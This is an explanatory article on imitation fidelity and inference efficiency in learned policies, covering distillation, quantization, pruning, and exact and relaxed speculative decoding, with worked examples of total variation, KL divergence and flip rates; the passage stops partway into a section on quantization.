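# Imitation fidelity and inference efficiency in learned policies

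## What does it mean for a faster policy to match its reference?

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and a learned policy gets those probabilities from training. Examples include a network that steers a robot arm and a large language model. For the language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The most capable learned policies are usually big and slow to run, so developers build faster copies, which seldom behave exactly like the originals. Someone then has to decide how much difference is acceptable and how much speed to give up for a closer match.

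The *reference* is the human, planner or other model whose behaviour is to be matched. The *imitator* is the policy that should match it, usually using less time or compute. *Fidelity* is how closely the imitator's choices match the reference's, whether or not those choices are good.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a model trained to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make in an online blitz game. On 884,049 test positions, its first choice matched the human's move 57.1% of the time. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because players of the same strength choose different moves in the same position. If they choose among three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities will still have the right first choice only 60% of the time.

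A slow planner can also be the reference. Stockfish 16 is a chess engine that searches through many continuations before it moves, and *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes an attempt to approximate it with a single network that does no search. The largest network played well but did not fully match Stockfish. When the reference is a large model, the imitator is often a smaller model of the same family. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts that Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1 and then training the smaller models on a larger model's outputs.

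### What the cheaper copies save

Five techniques come up again and again.

- Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that the student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities or just from text the teacher wrote. The student can be much smaller, which saves memory and arithmetic on every later decision.
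- Quantization stores a model's weights or activations (the intermediate values it computes) with fewer bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 at 4 bits, and the hardware has less data to move for each token.
- Pruning removes weights, layers or connections from a trained model. It saves memory, and it saves time too if the hardware can skip the missing parts.
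- Early exit lets a network answer from an intermediate layer when it is already confident, which saves the computation of the remaining layers. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, sped up text generation about threefold this way.
- Speculative decoding has a cheap draft model propose several tokens, which the large target model then checks together in one pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, cut waiting time by a factor of two to three on an 11-billion-parameter model.

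Developers often combine these, and one particular compressed copy, made with one method and one setting, is a *build*.

*Inference efficiency* is how little time, memory or money a policy needs to produce its actions after training. Latency is the time a user or a robot waits for an answer or an action. Memory use determines which devices can hold the policy. A method can improve one and worsen the other. Speculative decoding, for example, reduces latency but needs more memory, because it keeps the full target model and adds a draft model. It also does more arithmetic, because the target's work on rejected tokens is discarded. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that drafts of five tokens, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, would make generation 3.69 times as fast for 1.63 times the arithmetic, assuming that the draft model takes no time or arithmetic to run. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile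 when the hardware spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and has computing capacity to spare. Removing the search from a planner does not guarantee speed either. The chess networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* were too slow to do well in computer tournaments with limits on computation.

For a buyer, the most useful figure is often the cost per completed task, which accounts for answer length and failures. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) studies forms of speculative decoding that relax the check on drafted tokens, which can lead to longer answers. A copy that produces tokens 20% faster but writes 30% more of them takes about 8% longer to finish. Similarly, an original that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 11 cents per success on average. A copy that costs 6 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time costs 12 cents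 per success, even if detecting failures costs nothing.

### Four ways to count a mismatch

Suppose that in one situation the reference gives each action a the probability p(a), and the imitator gives it q(a). Total variation is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Forward and reverse KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) average the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Forward KL averages over the reference's choices and reverse KL over the imitator's:

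KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The flip rate ignores everything except the favourite. Over T situations, numbered t = 1 to T, it is

flip rate = (1/T) Σₜ 1[argmax pₜ ≠ argmax qₜ]

where argmax picks out the likeliest action and the bracket contributes 1 if the two policies have different favourites and 0 if they agree. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses this definition, and averages total variation and forward KL over the same positions.

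Take a reference with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an imitator with q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so total variation is 0.2. Forward KL is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0, or about 0.090 nats, and reverse KL is about 0.093. The favourite has changed from the first action to the second, so this situation counts as a flip. Two other imitators of the same reference show how far the measures can come apart:

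| Imitator's probabilities | Flip? | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | yes | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | no | 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.241 |
| (0.667, 0.333, 0) | no | 0.1 | infinite | 0.105 |

The imitator in the middle row is further from the reference than the one in the top row by every measure of distance, yet its most likely action is still the same as the reference's. The imitator in the bottom row never takes one of the reference's rare actions. This makes forward KL infinite, because the reference sometimes takes that action, but barely increases reverse KL. Reverse KL heavily penalises an imitator for putting probability on actions that are unlikely under the reference, as Song and Zheng explain.

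Total variation, the most direct of the four to interpret, is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any action or set of actions. For the most probable action to change, the old favourite's loss and the new one's gain must together cover the gap between them, and neither can exceed the total variation. Almeida Felicio proves that the change therefore requires a total variation of at least half the reference's lead, which is the gap between its two most probable actions. In the worked example, the lead is 0.3, so the minimum is 0.15. Where the reference splits 0.51 to 0.49, a total variation of just over 0.01 is enough.

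Published figures can leave out some of the differences between a copy and its reference. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied the word "flips" to compressed language models in a narrower sense, counting only answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by a further 20 to 40%. Almeida Felicio has the original model write a text and then scores both models at each position in it. This compares the models on the same text, but it leaves out how one changed choice can lead a copy into situations the reference would never have reached.

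### Fidelity is not accuracy

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's fidelity to its teacher from its generalization, or how well it predicts on unseen data. Accuracy puts only loose limits on fidelity. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly can disagree on up to 20 if they make their mistakes on different questions.

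Partial cancelling of this kind is common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a benchmark task, all from published item-by-item results. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on which questions they got right.

Conversely, two copies can be about equally faithful but differ greatly in quality. Almeida Felicio pruned one model, Gemma-3-4B, in two ways that gave the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also takes into account how strongly each weight's input activates, raised it by 4.8 points. That gain is an infidelity too, since a perfect copy would have repeated the original's mistakes.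 In some cases, reproducing mistakes is the goal. Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3, is designed to match human play at a given level "including mistakes", as *Playing Dumb* (2026) puts it, so a version that played better chess would be a worse imitator.

High agreement can also mislead, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle and strongest must agree on at least 70%, even though neither copied the other. As a control, they propose distilling a second student in the same way from a different, independently trained teacher, then checking whether the original student agrees with its own teacher more than the second student does.

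### Why people want a close match

People have usually tested the reference policy and want the results to hold for the faster copy. Dutta and colleagues describe the goal of quantization as a drop-in replacement that users will hardly notice. Some software depends on exact agreement, for example systems that reuse stored outputs or regression tests that compare successive versions of a model.

Safety tests are the most expensive to repeat, and European rules already allow some results to carry over to another model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, normally requires outside experts to evaluate the most advanced models. A developer can skip that step for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The newer model must raise no materially different risk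 scenario, score no higher on light-weight capability benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. In a talk on *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos says that if a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time, showing that Opus is safe could cover the smaller ones if they have similar safeguards. The conditions don't require counting changed decisions, so a copy could qualify with a fairly high flip rate as long as nobody knew of a dangerous difference.

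The other, more basic reason is that a perfect copy does nothing the original would not do, so if the original is safe in some setting, the copy is too. A safety argument for imitation starts from this fact, but it weakens quickly as the match becomes less exact. At a total variation distance of 0.2, the copy could take an action 21% of the time that the reference takes only 1% of the time.

### How strict the requirement can be

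Under the *same distribution* standard, the imitator must give every action exactly the probability that the reference gives it. Leviathan and colleagues prove that speculative decoding in its original form meets this standard with any draft model. The generated text can still differ between runs, and even a perfect copy will often pick a different action from the reference. If three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent draws agree only 46% of the time. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) covers methods that give up the exact distribution for more speed.

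*Same top choice* means that the faster policy and its reference always have the same most likely action, so the flip rate is zero. For a policy that always takes its most likely action (greedy decoding, in language models), this is equivalent to having the same distribution, because all the probability is on one action. It is a much weaker requirement for a policy that samples, as the middle row of the table shows.

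Even this standard needs some tolerance, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *SpecPilot* (2026) calls a system lossless if every token it accepts is the top choice of a pass over the exact target weights. Its outputs can still differ from ordinary decoding, but at the first difference in tests, one of the two competing tokens was at most about 1.26 times as likely as the other. Requiring identical text would therefore reject sound systems. Exact ties are not rare either. Almeida Felicio found them at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps with a common 16-bit number format. One solution, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) credits to Blagojevich and Sunderland, is to measure how often the uncompressed model's own choices change after a restart or a change of engine or batch, and to attribute to compression only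 the changes beyond that rate.

*Mismatch within a stated tolerance* allows a difference up to a set limit. Schuster and colleagues apply this to early exit and call it textual consistency. They choose a measure of dissimilarity between two texts, a limit δ and an error probability ε, then set the exit rule so that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the average dissimilarity between the early-exit text and the full model's text is no more than δ. This requires sample prompts but no correct answers. In one of their examples, two sentences about a concert differ only in the order of the adjectives "wonderful" and "long". A token-by-token comparison finds a mismatch at the first adjective, while a measure that ignores word order finds none. A tolerance therefore means little unless the measure is also stated. For example, the imitator in the table's bottom row would pass a total-variation limit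 of 0.15 but fail any finite limit on forward KL.

*Same outcomes* means comparing the policies' results, such as tasks solved or collisions avoided, instead of their choices. Schuster and colleagues also offer a version of this, called risk consistency, which limits how much worse the faster model may do than the full model against a set of acceptable answers. They suggest it for tasks with many acceptable outputs. "Same" still needs a margin here, because a small test can miss a real difference. None of the 16 eligible claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated one in advance. The requirement also covers only measured outcomes, so a copy that solves as many mathematics problems as its original may still respond differently to a dangerous request.

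## How much speed is available when the output must not change, and when it may?

A real gain in speed is possible even under the strictest standard, which requires the same output distribution. Speculative decoding achieves it because a language model has to generate tokens one at a time but can check several at once. Given five proposed tokens, the model can compute its probabilities at all five positions in a single pass, which on suitable hardware takes little longer than a pass for one. The target model is the reference, a faster draft model imitates it to propose tokens, and the check removes the draft's errors before they reach the output.

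### One round, step by step

At a given position, let p(a) be the target's probability for token a and q(a) the draft's. In the method of Leviathan and colleagues, one round goes like this:

1. The draft model samples N tokens one after another, and the program keeps the distribution q behind each of them.
2. The target model scores all N positions, and the position after them, in one pass.
3. From left to right, the program accepts each drafted token a with probability min(1, p(a)/q(a)). It always keeps a token that the draft underrates and sometimes throws out one that the draft overrates.
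4. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the residual, which is max(0, p(a) − q(a)) rescaled to sum to 1.
5. If every drafted token survives, it draws one extra token from the target's distribution at the last position.

Each target pass therefore yields between 1 and N + 1 tokens.

The proof that the output follows p is short. Token a can come out by two routes. Either the draft proposes it and the program accepts it, which happens with probability q(a) · min(1, p(a)/q(a)) = min(p(a), q(a)), or the program rejects some other proposal and draws a as the replacement. The overall chance of a rejection is D = 1 − Σ min(p, q). This equals Σ max(0, p − q), because min(p, q) and max(0, p − q) add up to p for every token, and p sums to 1. Rescaling the residual means dividing it by D, so D cancels and the second route contributes max(0, p(a) − q(a)).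 Adding the two routes gives

P(output = a) = min(p(a), q(a)) + max(0, p(a) − q(a)) = p(a)

The same argument holds at every position given the text so far, so the whole text follows the target model's distribution. In greedy decoding, the rule reduces to keeping a drafted token only if it is the target model's most probable token.

Take the earlier three-action example, with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a draft q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The program always keeps the first and third actions. It keeps the second with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it rejects 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all proposals, and the acceptance rate is 0.8. The residual is (0.2, 0, 0), so every replacement is the first action. The first action then comes out 0.4 + 0.2 = 60% of the time, the second 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and the third 10%, matching p exactly.

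That rate is one minus the total variation between draft and target, which was 0.2:

α = Σ min(p(a), q(a)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

No exact rule that starts from the draft's sample can accept more, because it can't keep token a more often than the draft proposes it, q(a), or more often than the target should produce it, p(a). Textbook rejection sampling accepts fewer proposals because it scales every acceptance down by the largest ratio p/q. That ratio is 1.5 here, so it would accept only two thirds of proposals. The draft's fidelity therefore affects the speed of generation but not the distribution of the text. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, checked this on real models by comparing about 9,200 tokens from speculative sampling with as many from ordinary sampling, and found no detectable difference in token frequencies.

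### What a round is worth

A round always yields one token. It yields a second if the first drafted token is accepted, a third if the first two are accepted, and so on. If each of the N drafted tokens has the same chance α of being accepted, the average yield is 1 + α + α² + … + αᴺ. For α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, the average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410, or 3.36 tokens.

Now let one draft step take a fraction c of the time of a target pass, and assume that checking the draft takes no longer than an ordinary pass. The round lasts 1 + Nc target passes, so

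speedup = (1 + α + α² + … + αᴺ) / (1 + Nc)

With c = 0.05, drafting four tokens gives a speedup of 3.36/1.2, or 2.8. If a draft step instead takes a quarter as long as a target step, the speedup is only 1.68. If drafting took no time, the speedup would approach 1/(1 − α), the reciprocal of the total variation, as drafts got longer. Here that limit is 5, and exceeding it requires a closer draft or a looser check. Some draft length gives a speedup if and only if α is greater than c.

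The draft model that imitates the target most faithfully often doesn't give the largest speedup. When Leviathan and colleagues sped up greedy translation with an 11-billion-parameter target model, the target accepted 82% of the tokens from an 800-million-parameter draft model and 75% of those from a 77-million-parameter one. Generation was 1.7 times as fast with the larger draft model and 3.4 times as fast with the smaller one. Even a lookup table that predicts each token from the previous one gave a 1.25-fold speedup with about 20% of its guesses accepted, because it takes almost no compute to run.

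### When exact decoding loses time

The time a draft model takes depends on software as much as on model size. *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Ribar and Balanca, 2026) timed a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model against a 32-billion-parameter target. The draft model took 27% of the target's time per token when running alone, but 85% inside the standard speculative mode of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With the same models, the same agreement between them (α = 0.8) and four drafted tokens, the formula gives a speedup of 1.63 at 27% and a slowdown to 0.77 at 85%.

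Chordiya tested five pairings of draft and target models on an Apple laptop. The best, a 0.5-billion-parameter draft for a 3-billion-parameter target, reached 1.61 times normal speed with six drafted tokens. Three of the five ran slower than ordinary decoding, at 0.33, 0.50 and 0.52 times normal speed with four drafted tokens. In the slowest, a draft step took 18.0 milliseconds, while the small quantized target took 13.6 milliseconds to generate a token on its own, so drafting would have been slower than ordinary decoding at any acceptance rate.

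The other cause, common to all three slow pairings, was that the software checked batches of two to seven tokens one position at a time instead of in parallel, reading the quantized target's weights again for each. Checking five tokens with a 7-billion-parameter target took 165 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as an ordinary step. At nine tokens or more, the software switched to a routine that reads the weights once, and the time fell to about 141 milliseconds. But later tokens in a draft are less likely to be accepted, since each counts only if all the earlier ones are accepted. In the best pairing, 66% of first tokens were accepted, but only 24% of fourth tokens were.

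The speedup is also smaller on busy servers. A server handling many requests at once has less spare computing capacity, so processing the extra positions adds more time. Xia and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which larger batches reduced the speedup.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof guarantees that speculative decoding reproduces whatever distribution the developer supplies as p, even if it is the wrong one. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for structured output, such as the JSON data format, in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. Serving software usually enforces a grammar by blocking illegal tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that two opening tokens are both legal and equally likely, but the model would go on to finish a valid string 90% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. Step-by-step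 blocking still picks each token half the time, whereas the model's own distribution over valid strings would pick the first 90% of the time and the second 10%.

In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the speculative decoder matched the step-by-step distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.007. That distribution differed from the one users probably want by 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of JSON strings. For balanced parentheses the distance was 0.996, which means the two distributions barely overlapped. That case is extreme because the unconstrained model almost never writes balanced parentheses of the required length. The JSON figures are more relevant to ordinary use, and are large enough to matter to anyone who treats the sampled outputs as the model's probabilities.

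The other gap between proof and practice is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A pass through a language model contains an enormous number of such sums, and fast GPU routines add the terms in an order that depends on the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its top choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on batch size as a primary reason why commercial models look random to users who have turned sampling off.

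Number format greatly affects how reproducible a model's output is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Results were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers, varied moderately with the 16-bit format FP16, and varied substantially with BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. Switching from 16 to 32 bits makes output more reproducible but slows inference, because the hardware must move twice as much data.

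Speculative decoding can change the output because checking five tokens in one pass uses a different batch shape from producing them one by one. On a quantized model, Chordiya found that changing the batch shape, with no drafting involved, shifted the raw scores by up to about 0.1, enough to reverse the top two tokens when their probabilities differed by 0.002 to 0.006. On a processor using 32-bit arithmetic, speculative and ordinary decoding produced identical text for all five test prompts.

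Even an unmodified model changes some of its greedy choices when the batch size changes, so any comparison with a copy has to allow for this baseline rate. The rate is far higher for whole texts than for single tokens, since one changed token can alter everything after it. If the original changes 0.1% of its choices this way, and changes at different positions are independent, about 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one change.

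In reinforcement learning, the same discrepancy affects the training signal. A fast serving program usually generates the model's attempts, and a separate training program computes their probabilities and updates the weights. The basic update formulas assume that the attempts came from the policy being trained. If the two programs round differently, the attempts came from a slightly different policy, and the trainer has to correct for this by weighting each attempt by the ratio of its probabilities under the two programs. Small differences multiply across tokens, so if the training program's probability is 0.1% higher for every token of a 1,000-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 2.7. The usual discrepancy is smaller because rounding errors go both ways and mostly cancel. A sampler that relaxes the check on drafted tokens adds a bias that need not cancel, and the trainer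 would then have to use the relaxed rule's probabilities instead of the target's.

### What relaxed rules really sample from

Relaxed, or lossy, rules accept tokens that the exact rule would reject. *Interpolation* replaces the target p in the check with the mixture wp + (1 − w)q. The output follows that mixture exactly, and the acceptance rate rises to 1 − w · TV(p, q). *Lenience*, which Leviathan and colleagues proposed alongside the exact method, multiplies q by a factor ℓ below 1 before the comparison. Tokens that the draft moderately overrates then keep the draft's probability, but no token can exceed p/ℓ. A *learned judge* is a classifier that decides which overrated tokens to accept. *Truncation* rules accept any drafted token from an allowed set, for example every token whose target probability is at least 30% of the highest.

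The table applies each rule to the same target, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a poorer draft, q = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

| Rule | Output distribution | Drafts accepted | Total variation from target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 70% | 0 |
| Interpolation, w = 0.5 | (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) | 85% | 0.15 |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 90% | 0.2 |
| Judge that approves only the second action | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 80% | 0.1 |
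| Truncation at 30% of the top probability | (0.43, 0.57, 0) | 70% | 0.27 |

In the truncation row, the target determines which actions are allowed, but their probabilities come from the draft, so the second action is more likely than the first. Ordinary truncated sampling from the target would have given (0.67, 0.33, 0).

For interpolation, lenience and the judge, the share of rejected drafts and the distance from the target add up to 0.3, the total variation between draft and target. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that no rule can make this sum smaller. *Speculative Diffusion Is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the output may differ from the target by a total variation of ε, interpolation achieves the highest possible acceptance, 1 − TV(p, q) + ε. Each additional percentage point of acceptance therefore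 requires at least one point of total variation. The theorem covers only single tokens and rules that fix the relaxed distribution before the draft is known, so it doesn't establish what happens over a whole answer.

It also treats all mismatches of the same size as equally bad, though some do more harm than others. In the table, interpolation doubles the probability of the rare third action, while the judge leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues give two examples from arithmetic word problems. In one, the draft used different connecting words and the answer was still right. In the other, accepted mismatches led to a price of $49 instead of $41 for a pair of shoes. To address this, they train a small network to set the mixing weight at each token, using a reward for correct answers and a bonus for acceptance.

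### Which mismatches hurt accuracy

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, a study from July 2026, examines why relaxed rules so often look harmless. Truncation rules look harmless largely because they are compared with an untruncated target. Cutting off unlikely tokens tends to improve a model's accuracy by itself, which can hide the accuracy that a truncation rule loses. When the study compared one such rule, SpecCascade, with the target under the same truncation, the rule scored 0.38 points lower on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points lower on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The exact size of the AIME gap is uncertain because a year's AIME has only 30 questions, so 6.67 points is a difference of two questions. The direction is better supported, because truncation rules also scored below their matched baselines on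 four other benchmarks.

The losses were larger with EAGLE-3, a more elaborate drafting system that proposes a tree of alternatives. On a set of harder mathematics problems, a truncation rule called typical acceptance produced 163 tokens a second, against 140 for the matched baseline. Its accuracy was 69.8%, against 76.1% for the baseline and 73.2% for the same system without truncation.

For the mixing rules, the study attributes the damage to overshoot, where the draft gives a token a much higher probability than the target does. The researchers tested this with an ablation on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, using a 72-billion-parameter target and a 0.5-billion-parameter draft. They started from interpolation and added one part of lenience in each test. With only lenience's cap on overshoot, the pass rate stayed between 75.1% and 75.9%, about level with exact decoding, even when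 the draft had 80% of the weight. With only lenience's treatment of tokens that the draft underrates, the pass rate was between 50.3% and 66.1%. Interpolation is optimal by total variation but still does badly here, which is a good reason to doubt that total variation alone can serve as a tolerance.

But the cap also reduced the number of tokens accepted per step, from between 6 and 9 to about 5.6. Most of the extra acceptance had come from the tokens that caused the damage. Leviathan and colleagues had raised the speedup on translation from 2.5x to 5x by letting any token reach ten times its proper probability, but they gave no translation scores for those settings.

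Learned judges did best of the mixing rules in the July study, and on mathematics the judge was more accurate than exact decoding. How well a judge works depends on its training examples. When the researchers changed the mix from nine parts mathematics and one part code to the reverse, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 64.5% on mathematics and, despite the larger share of code, from 76.7% to 57.9% on programming. The code source had only 880 problems, against 7,473 for mathematics, which may partly explain the drop.

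Departing from the target can also improve the output. Xia and colleagues tested a rule that lowers the scores of tokens the draft model favours. The rule raised accuracy on the AIME with weak draft models, but it slowed decoding because fewer draft tokens were accepted.

### Longer answers can cancel the gain

All the speed figures for relaxed rules so far count tokens, per step or per second. That is a fair measure for exact decoding, which preserves the distribution of answers and therefore their average length. A relaxed rule can change the length, so Xia and colleagues multiply the speedup by the ratio of the two average lengths. With weak draft models, they saw reasoning models give rambling or repetitive answers, sometimes so long that decoding took more time under the relaxed rule than under the exact one. Earlier evaluations were unlikely to detect this. Wang and colleagues, for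 instance, related acceptance to the time needed to generate 128 tokens, and fixing the number of tokens hides any change in length.

*Acceptance Is Not Speed* (October 2026) compares five relaxed rules with exact decoding on the same prompts, across six benchmarks and twelve pairs of target and draft, for a total of 360 combinations. The main results use each rule's loosest setting. On average, the relaxed rules produced 1.34 times as many tokens per round as exact decoding, but the answers were 1.54 times as long.

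The condition for a real gain follows from counting rounds. Let G be the average number of tokens that a round produces, including the replacement or extra token at its end. An answer of L tokens then takes about L/G rounds. Every round costs N draft steps and one check, whichever rule is in use, so the decoding time is proportional to the number of rounds:

relaxed time / exact time ≈ (L_relaxed / L_exact) × (G_exact / G_relaxed)

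The relaxed rule saves time only if this is below 1, which means that

G_relaxed / G_exact > L_relaxed / L_exact

A relaxed rule reduces the number of rounds only if it increases tokens per round by a larger factor than it increases output length. With N drafted tokens, a round produces at most N + 1 tokens, which limits the possible gain. Exact decoding for Llama-3.1-8B with an EAGLE-3 draft averaged 2.67 tokens per round with six drafted tokens, so no relaxation could increase that average by more than a factor of 7/2.67, or 2.6. With the CACTUS rule, the same pair's answers were almost nine times as long on average and took about four times as many rounds.

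Results that bad are the exception. Across the 360 combinations, the relaxed rule needed 0.93 times as many rounds as exact decoding at the median, but 1.10 times as many on average, because a minority of combinations needed far more. Answer lengths were similarly skewed, with a median of 1.08 times the exact length and a mean of 1.54 times. The relaxed rule needed more rounds than exact decoding in 114 combinations, and clearly more in 67 of them. On the two pairs that the study timed in detail, the median time was 1.01 times that of exact decoding. Relaxing the match can therefore slow decoding as well as reduce fidelity.

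The five rules relax exact decoding in different ways. Mentored decoding raises the acceptance chance of every token by the same factor, and CACTUS raises the probability of whichever token the draft proposed, up to a limit on KL divergence. Fuzzy decoding accepts the draft's token wherever the two distributions are similar. One form of speculative cascades accepts the draft's token when the draft is about as confident as the target, and the other accepts individual tokens that are close in probability to the target's top choice. The table gives averages relative to exact decoding, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

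| Rule | Tokens per round | Answer length | Rounds needed | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentored decoding | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 3 |
| CACTUS | 1.74 | 2.51 | 1.31 | 19 |
| Cascade, by confidence | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 14 |
| Fuzzy decoding | 1.22 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 21 |
| Cascade, by token | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Accuracy fell by two percentage points or more in 198 of the 300 combinations with gradable answers. The largest reductions in rounds tended to be useless because accuracy fell too far. For one model on programming problems, CACTUS cut the rounds to 0.44 times the number the exact method needed, but the share of problems solved fell from 58% to 2%.

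The token-based cascade, the rule that relaxes least, did best. It accepts some extra tokens, but it can also reject some that exact decoding would keep. The extra tokens it accepted were nearly always the target's first or second choice, with a median target probability of 0.29, compared with medians between 0.01 and 0.09 for the other rules. However, part of its advantage may come from avoiding unlikely tokens, because the October study compares it with a target that samples from its full distribution. Its trusted set has the same form as SpecCascade's allowed set in the July study, where the rule lost to a target with the same truncation.

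Those unlikely tokens seem to make answers longer. When the researchers kept exact decoding but raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, which also lets in more unlikely tokens, answers to grade-school problems became 1.27 times as long. In reasoning models, nearly all the extra text was in the reasoning before the final answer. On easy problems, at least half of the extra text came after the model had written the correct result. The researchers don't explain why an unlikely token would make a model keep reasoning.

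Cutting the reasoning short improves accuracy. When the researchers forced 1,132 relaxed runs that were still reasoning near their length limit to stop and answer, correct answers rose from 126 to 439. This saved very little time, because the runs had already used most of their allowed length.

Relaxing the acceptance rule worked better when the draft was a small, complete model from the target's own family. With Qwen3-1.7B drafting for Qwen3-8B, answers became 10% shorter on average and the number of rounds fell by 29%, with an accuracy loss in only 4 of 25 graded combinations. Drafts that read the target's internal activations, such as EAGLE-3, did much worse. Xia and colleagues found the same divide. Specialised drafting modules only have to predict a few tokens ahead and can leave the rest to the target's corrections. A relaxed rule removes some of those corrections, and such a module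 is a poor language model without them. Sampling settings also matter. At the lower temperature recommended for Qwen3-8B, three of the rules stopped lengthening answers on the two benchmarks tested at that setting.

A developer who wants more speed can often get it by changing the draft length before relaxing the acceptance rule. When Xia and colleagues paired a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one, exact decoding accepted an average of 2.1 out of three drafted tokens, or 4.3 out of ten. If a draft step takes 5% as long as a target pass, the longer draft raises the speedup from 2.7 to 3.5 without changing the output distribution. Adding the mildest version of CACTUS would raise it to 4.1, before any correction for longer answers. If a draft step takes 20% as long, drafting ten tokens would be slower than drafting three, so the best length has to be found for each system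 by timing it. A relaxed rule also needs accuracy tests on every task the model will face, because the same CACTUS setting reduced accuracy considerably more on the AIME than on a set of graduate-level science questions.

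## What changes in a model's decisions when it is quantized or pruned?

A quantized or pruned model usually replaces the original, and nothing checks its choices, so every changed decision reaches the output. In exact speculative decoding, by contrast, a draft model's mistakes only slow generation, because the target model checks every token.

### How rounding changes a choice

A language model gives each possible token a score, which is a long sum of weights multiplied by activations, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In a toy model with two actions and activations of 2 and 1, action A has weights 0.34 and 0.52, so it scores 0.68 + 0.52 = 1.20. Action B has weights 0.46 and 0.24 and scores 1.16. Rounding every weight to one decimal place changes the scores to 1.1 and 1.2, so B becomes the more probable action. A's lead fell by 0.14, from 0.04 to −0.10. If A had led by 0.5,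 it would still have ranked first after the same fall.

Pruning also changes the scores, because it sets some weights to zero. Removing the smallest weight here, 0.24, would lower B's score to 0.92 and leave A ahead.

In a large model, thousands of such errors add up, and their combined effect on the final scores closely resembles random noise. Let m be the top-scoring option's lead over the runner-up, and let ε be the noise that compression adds to that lead. The runner-up overtakes when m + ε < 0. If ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of this is 50% at an exact tie, 16% when m is σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ.

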